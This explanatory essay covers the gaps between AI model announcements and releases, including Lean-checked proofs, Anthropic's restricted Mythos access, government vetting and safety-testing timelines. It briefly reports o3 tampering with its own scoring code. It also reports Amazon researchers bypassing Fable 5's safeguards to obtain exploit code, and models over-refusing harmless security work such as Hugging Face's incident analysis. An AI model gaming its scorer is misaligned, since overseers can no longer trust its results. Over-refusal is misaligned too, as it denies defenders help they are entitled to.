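The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students six problems, each worth seven points. On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that an experimental model had solved five of the problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. On 21 July Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of reasoning in parallel.

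Both models had written their proofs in ordinary mathematical language within the students' time limits, and both companies published them. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. OpenAI's score therefore had less independent support when it was announced, although any mathematician could check the proofs.

The companies then disagreed about when they should have announced their results. Demis Hassabis wrote that Google had waited because the olympiad's board had asked AI companies to hold back their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, replied that OpenAI had not been in touch with the board, but that one organiser had asked it to wait until after the closing ceremony and it had done so. Both accounts could be true.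 OpenAI had not joined the official grading, so it did not have to follow the same timetable and could announce first.

Google offered a related product sooner, releasing Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 1 August, eleven days after its announcement. As with o3, the public got a modified version of the system that had earned the score. Google had made it faster for everyday use, and in the company's own tests it reached only bronze level on the same exam. Google gave the gold-level version to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

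Wei had said that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. On 27 November, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, a third company, DeepSeek, released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which it reported had also reached gold level on the 2025 problems. DeepSeek's result was weaker evidence, because solutions to the problems had been public for months. But people could download the model and try it on other problems, which they could not do with OpenAI's.

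### Proofs from internal models in 2026

Research problems are harder to grade than olympiad problems, which have known solutions and can be graded in a few hours. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, acknowledging that it was hard to establish whether the proofs were correct without expert review.

Since then OpenAI has increasingly used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. At the end of July it published ten results from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", with proofs in Lean. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reported that OpenAI put the cost of each at less than $2,000 but had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. OpenAI has since launched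 GPT-6 Astra. Because it described the earlier model only as an internal version, outsiders can't tell whether customers received the same one, as they couldn't with o3.

OpenAI began training another internal model on 28 August 2026. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that this model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. OpenAI did not publish the wider collection of results until 6 October. For those 15 days, mathematicians did not know how the model had solved most of the problems, and anyone halfway through a proof had reason to worry that the work was already redundant.

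The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel that OpenAI was consulting, asked mathematicians about that situation and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), published on 29 September, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the group warned of "a two-tier system" in which the companies outpace everyone else.

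OpenAI adopted some of the group's other recommendations, such as publishing how much computing it had used, but not that one. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI argued that it had to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. It added that it was "working to responsibly release the model" but gave no date.

The October collection held 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI kept adding to it, and on 24 November it published a paper on how the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) grows with n, one of the central questions in the theory of computing. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications. Since 1969 researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and many expected the best possible value to be 2. OpenAI's model produced a proof that the best possible value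 is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, and OpenAI published a version of the result in Lean.

In early October OpenAI published the first half of the proof, a method that reaches an exponent of 9/4, and several mathematicians soon proved the same bound themselves. Shpilka (2026) wrote up the argument for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The 111-page November paper gives the second half, an argument that no method can do better. For two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, its bound is about 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, compared with a billion multiplications for the school method. The result won't make today's chips faster, because it concerns how the number of operations grows for very large tables.

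In late July, a few days before OpenAI published its ten proofs, Anthropic also used a restricted model to find weaknesses in cryptography, the methods used to encrypt data. It did not plan to make the model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Willison, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and prompted the model for "genuinely hard findings."

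Unlike in the earlier cases, outsiders can use these results at once, even if they never get the model. Watching Sora's sample clips did not let anyone make a video with it, but a mathematician can immediately study the matrix proof and build on it. Engineers have to account for a newly found weakness in encryption whether or not they can use the model that found it.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

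The 2023 Gemini video showed selected and edited answers, and viewers could not repeat the exchange. A test score is better evidence, but it depends on the number of attempts, the amount of computing used, the training data and the answer key, and outsiders need access to the model to measure it again. They waited four months for access to o3, and the model released then differed from the one announced.

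A reader can check a Lean proof with only the proof and a computer. The number of attempts the company discarded doesn't matter, because choosing among attempts can't make a false proof pass. If nobody had solved the problem before, the model also can't have memorised the answer. Such a proof is a costly signal, in the sense used earlier for announcements, because a company without a way to find it would have nothing to publish.

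A reader still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement, but this takes much less work than reading the whole proof. For the summer's ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counted twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

The matrix result shows why the statement matters. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) found that the Lean version covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper's theorem also allows division. This makes little difference to the exponent, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can usually be removed without changing it. But the Lean proof does not cover the paper's exact operation counts, including the 2.8 million in the example above.

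Many of OpenAI's results have no such check. By 25 November the collection had grown to 730 manuscripts, and about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026). OpenAI calls the collection "raw research data" and has warned that the unchecked papers may contain errors. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none checked in Lean, after someone found a sign error.

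OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and it identified one whose text a person had edited for readability. Readers have to rely on the company's word for this, because even a perfect proof can't show who did the work. A proof produced with staff guiding the model through the hard steps would also pass Lean's checks.

The amount of computing required is also uncertain. OpenAI estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, but it had given the model about 4,000 problems. If the failures took as much computing as the successes, the total was equivalent to about 12,000 hours, or 32 for each of the 372 groups of results. That is still little computing for a solution to an open research problem, but it is about ten times OpenAI's estimate.

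The same numbers give a rough estimate of reliability: if each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of those it tried. That would be a remarkable rate for open problems, and the rate should be higher on easier questions. But customers need to know how often the model is right on ordinary work and whether it reports its failures. A collection of successes doesn't show either, however carefully a computer has checked them.

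Readers also cannot use a proof to predict a release, because a company that finds a proof once, on whatever hardware it has, may still be unable to serve the model to millions of people at a price they will pay. OpenAI had not released the model behind the October papers by 25 November, 65 days after it announced the hundred solved problems. The model also had no public name, so its gap has no clear starting date. If OpenAI later sells a model derived from it under a new name, the records may show a gap of zero even though the company demonstrated the ability months earlier.

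## Restricted first access: waitlists, partner programmes and government approval

A company can let some outsiders use a model before releasing it to everyone. It can admit people from a waitlist, choose partners itself, or start with customers whom a government has approved. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used the last two methods for their most capable new models, mainly because the models were good at finding flaws in software.

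### Waitlists

A company can use a waitlist to ration a product it can't yet supply to everyone. It can let in more people as it adds computing capacity or fixes faults, and pause if something goes wrong. Microsoft opened a waitlist on 7 February 2023, when it announced Bing Chat, a search-engine chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Two days later Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that more than a million people had joined. Microsoft ended the waitlist on 4 May, 86 days after the announcement.

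A waitlist lets a company publish a sign-up count before it has many users. But the count is weak evidence of demand, because joining is free and doesn't commit anyone to using the product. Microsoft moved people up the queue for its Bing chatbot if they made its products their defaults or installed the Bing app, so the waitlist also promoted other products. The share of people still using the chatbot a month after admission would have been better evidence of demand.

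The length of a queue is also weak evidence of how good a model is, since the people waiting haven't tried the model. Only 230 people were waiting for Kimi K3's weights, but most people curious about the model could already use it in Moonshot's app.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In a partner programme, the company chooses who gets access, usually because it wants them to do particular work. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a full system card, but did not release the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

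The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They could use the model through Anthropic or several cloud companies, including AWS, which labelled it a "Gated Research Preview" in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

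Many partners had already used the model for several weeks by 7 April, so their head start was longer than the public dates suggest.

A list of named partners is better evidence of a model's ability than a waitlist. The partners could test Mythos Preview on their own software, and outsiders could ask them what it had found. But the partners were not neutral, because they were using the model for free. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had a commercial interest in it because they offered it through their cloud services.

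The flaws themselves are stronger evidence. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described a few that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

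For many flaws that developers had not yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the details. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recalculate the codes and confirm that it had the same details on 7 April. The hashes make its claims more credible, because a company that had invented the flaws would have nothing to reveal later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

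On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Fable 5 was a general release, while Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers Fable 5 users' questions about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, according to *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

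Fable 5 was on sale for three days. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either version. Anthropic said in its announcement, reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026), that the letter gave no details of the government's national security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

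Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but at least one outside expert agreed. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity specialist at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government may have had other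 evidence, but it has not published any.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports. The government lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Some organisations therefore regained access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, before the public could use Fable 5 again.

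Anthropic also added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. It blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless programming work more often too. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and computing capacity to test them.

Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November, Fable 5.2 is generally available, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Since 6 October, security teams have applied for one of three levels of access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which now includes the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic still decides which applicants to accept.

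The gap now depends on what a customer wants to do. Anthropic announced and released Fable 5 on the same day, so its gap was zero. Someone who wanted a model of this class for ordinary programming waited 63 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview. For someone who wants its full ability to find and exploit software flaws, the gap has not yet ended.

### The June executive order

On 2 June, a week before the release of Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order on vetting advanced models. He had planned to sign it on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could harm American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

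Under the order, officials develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government early access to these models. They may also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get access before the public, which Mondaq points out gives the government a say in the selection. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or advance approval.

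ABC News describes the 30 days as a review before a model's public release, while Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes them as a period before release to the other trusted partners. If the law firm is right, the public could wait much longer than 30 days, because the partners' period of access would come after the government's.

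### GPT-5.6: 13 days

The voluntary process didn't exist yet when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, because officials had until 1 August to design it. OpenAI had been showing the models to the government for about a month. On 26 June it announced them and opened a preview to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites The Information's report that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration would approve customers case by case.

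OpenAI used milder language in its own post, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But it also told reporters that customers needed government clearance, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

OpenAI objected to this arrangement becoming normal because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that its tests couldn't cover every way people might use the flagship model, Sol, or combine it with other tools. Sol had found flaws in Firefox and in Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for critical cyber risk. The government's request probably affected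 the timing more than OpenAI's uncertainty did, since OpenAI said it preferred not to stagger its releases.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. General availability began on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement, although Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) warned that access might take another day to reach everyone.

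A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this and said "No such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the terms of the executive order. But the Commerce Department had just used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing a voluntary request might harm the company.

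On 4 August, AI companies met officials in Washington to review a draft of the new process. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know which models the process covers, what level of ability triggers a review, or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune (2026).

A government-approved list shows that officials take a model's abilities seriously, which can be good publicity even for a company that objects to the list. But outsiders learned less from OpenAI's list than from Project Glasswing's, because OpenAI had not named any of its roughly 20 customers when the preview began, so nobody could ask them what the model had done. It's also hard to know how many of the 13 days OpenAI would have chosen on its own, which makes it harder to compare the companies' speed.

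### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Anthropic gave only security reasons for the restriction. It said it first needed safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and would try them on a less capable Opus model. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that explanation in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. But secrecy can also be good marketing, and Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to serve everyone.

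The evidence for the safety explanation is good. The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg were real, and the projects' developers fixed them. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network break-in with many steps. Anthropic also followed its plan. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and it then released the model with the dangerous abilities blocked. Anthropic would have had less reason to do that work if it only wanted to seem cautious.

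The announcement was nevertheless good publicity. Anthropic had given partners the model in private for weeks, so it could have continued without telling the public. Anthropic would presumably answer that it couldn't privately contact everyone who needed to prepare. It said that other developers would soon have similar models, that it wanted to share what the partners learned with the whole industry, and that maintainers of open-source software could apply for access. These are good reasons to announce the programme, but they don't explain why Anthropic also published scores showing that Mythos Preview was the best model yet at a variety of programming tasks.

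If the main aim was publicity, the strategy had serious drawbacks. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales, and its warning made officials more concerned about its models. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "got everyone really worried", though even Sacks thought there was "some truth" in the warning. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June was another setback, but Anthropic probably didn't foresee it in April, so it is weak evidence of the company's motive.

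Most of the evidence on computing capacity comes from prices. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5, which sold for $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to buy extra credits. Both facts suggest the models were expensive to run. But the $100 million of free use was enough for 800 billion output tokens at Mythos Preview's later price, so Anthropic had at least some capacity to spare.

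A shortage of capacity may have lengthened the wait between April and June, but it can't explain why Anthropic still restricts Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and should need about the same amount of computing, yet Anthropic sells Fable 5 to everybody and makes organisations apply for Mythos 5. The main difference between them is the safeguards, so safety is the best explanation for the restriction. The wish for publicity probably affected how much Anthropic said about Mythos.

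### What rivals did next

A month later, on 7 May, OpenAI announced a limited preview of its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026). When it previewed GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of using software flaws to mount attacks, while using about a third of the output tokens.

OpenAI made Sol available, with safeguards, to anyone willing to pay on 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported that Meta made a new model, Muse Spark 1.1, available on the same day. Anthropic's decision to hold a model back did not persuade these rivals to wait for long, but the releases don't show that its announcement made them move faster, because both companies may already have been planning to release their models.

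### Restricted access as a head start for defenders

Two papers from 2026 examine when restricting access to a model makes computer systems safer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case with three parties: a laboratory with a new model, a defender who wants to fix software and an attacker who wants to exploit it. The laboratory chooses a window of W weeks in which only the defender has the new model and the attacker uses the previous one.

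The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises its chance of success, except that shipping a finished patch always succeeds.

An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. The damage is proportional to the share of unpatched computers, which falls steadily to zero over the nine weeks after the patch ships. Landolt and colleagues based the nine weeks on how long the software industry takes to fix a known flaw, which is about 63 days on average.

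The laboratory then chooses W to maximise

defender's welfare − c·W

where c is the cost to the laboratory of holding the model back for another week.

If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up these averages shows why the window helps. The table uses the paper's estimates for a single flaw and leaves out the attacker's option of studying the patch:

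| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until patch ships | Weeks until exploit is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

If both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender gets Mythos Preview, the patch ships a week and a half before the exploit is ready. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to its having fewer steps to complete, but by their own estimates the defender finishes first with GPT-4o. The attacker overtakes the defender with later models because they are much better at writing exploits, with the weekly chance of success rising from 4% to 26%.

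The full model gives similar results. If both sides always have the same AI model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's welfare almost unchanged. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the frequency falls to 0.26.

Landolt and colleagues estimate that the best early-access window for defenders with Mythos Preview has a median of 12 weeks when there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks (about 168 days), their main result, when there are two. They ran the one-flaw case 150 times with slightly different estimates of the models' abilities. The best window was between 9 and 15 weeks in the middle 80% of runs, and some early access for defenders was the best choice in 95% of runs. For three earlier pairs of models, the median window ranged from 11 to 25 weeks.

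The true uncertainty is larger than the 9-to-15-week range. GPT-5.1, playing five security experts, estimated the weekly chances of success from published test results, and the range reflects only the disagreement among these simulated experts. It leaves out uncertainty about c, the cost of waiting to a laboratory, for which there are no public data. Landolt and colleagues chose a value at which the decision was not obvious, and a higher one would shorten the window. They say the model identifies a good strategy rather than a precise duration, and the jump from 12 weeks to 24 after adding a single flaw supports that caution.

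These windows are hard to compare with the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, because Anthropic's window did not clearly end on 9 June. Fable 5 blocks the tasks an attacker would want, so attackers did not get the new model in the sense that Landolt and colleagues mean. A competitor could have ended the window instead. Landolt and colleagues' model includes only one laboratory, but OpenAI put a comparable AI model on sale after 13 weeks, so Anthropic could not have guaranteed defenders a 24-week head start.

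### When restriction delays defenders more than attackers

Landolt and colleagues assume that the laboratory decides when attackers get the new ability. Commey instead assumes that both attackers and defenders look for substitutes when they are denied access. A hostile government might steal the model, train its own or use a foreign one. A small company's security team or a volunteer who maintains free software usually has fewer options.

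In Commey's model, a capable attacker finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ_S per year and a typical defender at a rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. Restriction therefore gives capable attackers more time with the technology than typical defenders whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D.

Commey's illustrative rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of restriction, 61% of attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. Immediate release would have given the technology to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, 82% of attackers and 22% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year and would gain the technology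 from immediate release.

Even if attackers find substitutes for a restricted model faster than defenders do, that isn't enough to justify release. Many potential attackers have little skill or money and almost no chance of finding a substitute, so restriction keeps nearly all of them out. Commey also counts permanence as a drawback of releasing weights, since nobody can recall copied files.

The paper also has a formula for whether a partner programme works. Let μ be the rate at which chosen partners turn access into working protection, and τ the length of the programme in years. The chance that a partner finishes before an attacker finds a substitute and before the public release is

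μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, so partners need nearly five months on average. At that rate, a nine-week programme succeeds 33% of the time and a 24-week programme 58% of the time. Even a programme that never ended would succeed only 72% of the time, because some attackers would find a substitute first. With slower partners (μ = 0.5) and much faster attackers (λ_S = 4), a year-long programme succeeds only 11% of the time. The speed of the partners' work can therefore matter more than the length of the head start.

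Commey compares four policies: permanent restriction, early access for defenders followed by release of the weights, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with few safeguards. At the baseline values, early access for defenders does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The best early-access period is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because the paper's model allows a maximum of two years.

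Across 2,048 other combinations of values, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and release with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges of values Commey allowed. The share for permanent restriction ranged from 8% to 32% as those ranges widened. Anthropic has not proposed releasing the weights of Mythos, so the comparison of access rates is more relevant to its decision than the ranking of the four policies.

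Restrictions can slow defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model it ran on its own machines. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much they delay defenders, but Anthropic has acknowledged that Fable 5 refuses many harmless security requests.

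### What neither model measures

Both papers' conclusions depend on how long capable attackers need to get an equivalent model, which neither paper measures. Landolt and colleagues let the laboratory set the date, and Commey picks an illustrative rate. Open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, which is a useful clue. But an attacker might steal a model sooner, or need months to learn to use one that anyone can download.

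How quickly the defenders work is also largely unknown. Landolt and colleagues cite a report from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, that it used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This shows that a well-staffed partner made good use of early access, but not how long the fixes took to reach people's computers or how a volunteer with no security team would have managed. In July the US government opened a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to pass flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them, but its announcement gave no figures on how quickly those people fix them.

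The papers also disagree about whether a company's own interests lead it to restrict a model for too short or too long a time. Landolt and colleagues argue that waiting costs the laboratory money, so it may end the restriction too soon. Commey points out that a company can profit from controlling access, so it may restrict a model for longer than is good for society. Anthropic probably faced both pressures, since it lost general sales but gained publicity and close relationships with some of the world's largest companies.

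Both models also leave out the announcement itself. On 7 April, Anthropic told attackers as well as defenders that an AI model could find serious flaws in every major operating system. In Commey's model, attackers work harder to get a substitute when they value it more, so a striking announcement could shorten the head start the restriction was meant to give defenders. Anthropic could have avoided this by running Project Glasswing in secret, but then software maintainers it had not contacted would not have known to apply.

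## Whether the waiting period is used for safety testing

Companies often mention safety when they postpone a model they have already announced. One view is that a long gap gives testers time to find problems before the public can use the model. The opposite view is that an announcement creates a deadline, and a company that is running late will cut testing to meet it.

Suppose a company promises a model in ten weeks and plans to spend seven finishing it and three on safety testing. If finishing takes nine weeks, the company can release the model two weeks late or release it on time after one week of testing. If it had announced nothing, it could have moved the date without embarrassment. An outsider who knows only that the gap was ten weeks can't tell whether testing lasted three weeks or one.

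Deciding between the two views would require knowing when testers first got the version that customers later received, and whether the company moved the release date when testers needed more time. It would also help to compare models that had a public release date with similar models that didn't. Companies publish some of this information, but seldom all of it for the same model.

### Testing times from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

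OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). It announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and gave paying ChatGPT subscribers access the same day. For those subscribers, the safety work came before the announcement, and there was no waiting period after it.

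Two years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (11 April 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester said that this was the time to be "more cautious, not less". The real reduction was probably smaller than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests, because the six months included research and changes to the model, while the shorter figure was the time given to evaluators.

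The newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story. A spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and when a model needs stronger safeguards. This reply about procedure did not directly answer the question, which was about time. OpenAI could reasonably argue that faster tests need not be worse, since a company with automated tests may learn in three days what once took three weeks.

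After testing o3 that April, the non-profit evaluator METR wrote that it had worked "in a relatively short time" and had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes a passage in which METR said it expected higher scores with more effort. A short test of this kind can reveal a dangerous ability, but failure to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

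According to a correction to *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR had not intended to suggest that it had less time to test o3 than its predecessor, o1. OpenAI's system card for o3 says METR's work spanned 15 days. METR had received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a version saved during development, one week before that model's release that February.

Fifteen days is about an eighth of the 117 days between o3's announcement and its release. In December, OpenAI had also invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access, but it later released a different model, so any findings from the first might not have applied to the second. METR tested earlier checkpoints of the released model, but its tests were still useful. It found that o3 had tampered with the code that scored its work in 5 of 24 attempts at one programming task.

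The best evidence that a deadline can cut testing short is the launch of GPT-4o, when the safety teams reportedly had nine days for testing and were refused more. But OpenAI had reportedly chosen the launch date because of Google's conference, and had not promised it to the public. GPT-4o's voice feature is evidence for the opposite view, because OpenAI released it later than it had publicly promised and used part of the extra time for safety work.

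The 2026 cases are also mixed. The US government, which had asked for the delay, did more safety testing during the 13-day gap for GPT-5.6. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, which left room for long tests, but the dates don't show how much of that time it spent on testing.

### OpenAI's open-weight model: 127 days

On 31 March 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June he postponed it, saying that an unexpected research breakthrough needed more time, ActuIA reported. On 11 July, a few days before the new launch date, he postponed it again, writing that "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He added that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT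 Model Has Been Delayed Again*. OpenAI released the model on 5 August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

OpenAI released gpt-oss 127 days after first announcing it and 25 days after postponing it for the second time. The 127-day figure relies on a loose definition of an announcement, since in March the model had no name and OpenAI had not presented it as finished. By the stricter definition, OpenAI announced gpt-oss on its release day, so the gap was zero.

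Safety was the stated reason for only the last 25 days, about a fifth of the wait. The subject of the tests that OpenAI published in August fits that reason well. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore made the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss they could, assuming an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

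OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. It then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. The biology version did worse than o3 on every internal test but one, where it scored one point higher. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional-level exercises. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving a novice real help in creating a known threat.

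The timing is less consistent with the delay being used for safety testing. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the fine-tuned model for OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues write that SecureBio finished before the release of two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Kimi K2 came out in the same week as the second postponement, according to Particle's *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI therefore had outside results on a deliberately dangerous version of its model by about the day Altman asked for more time.

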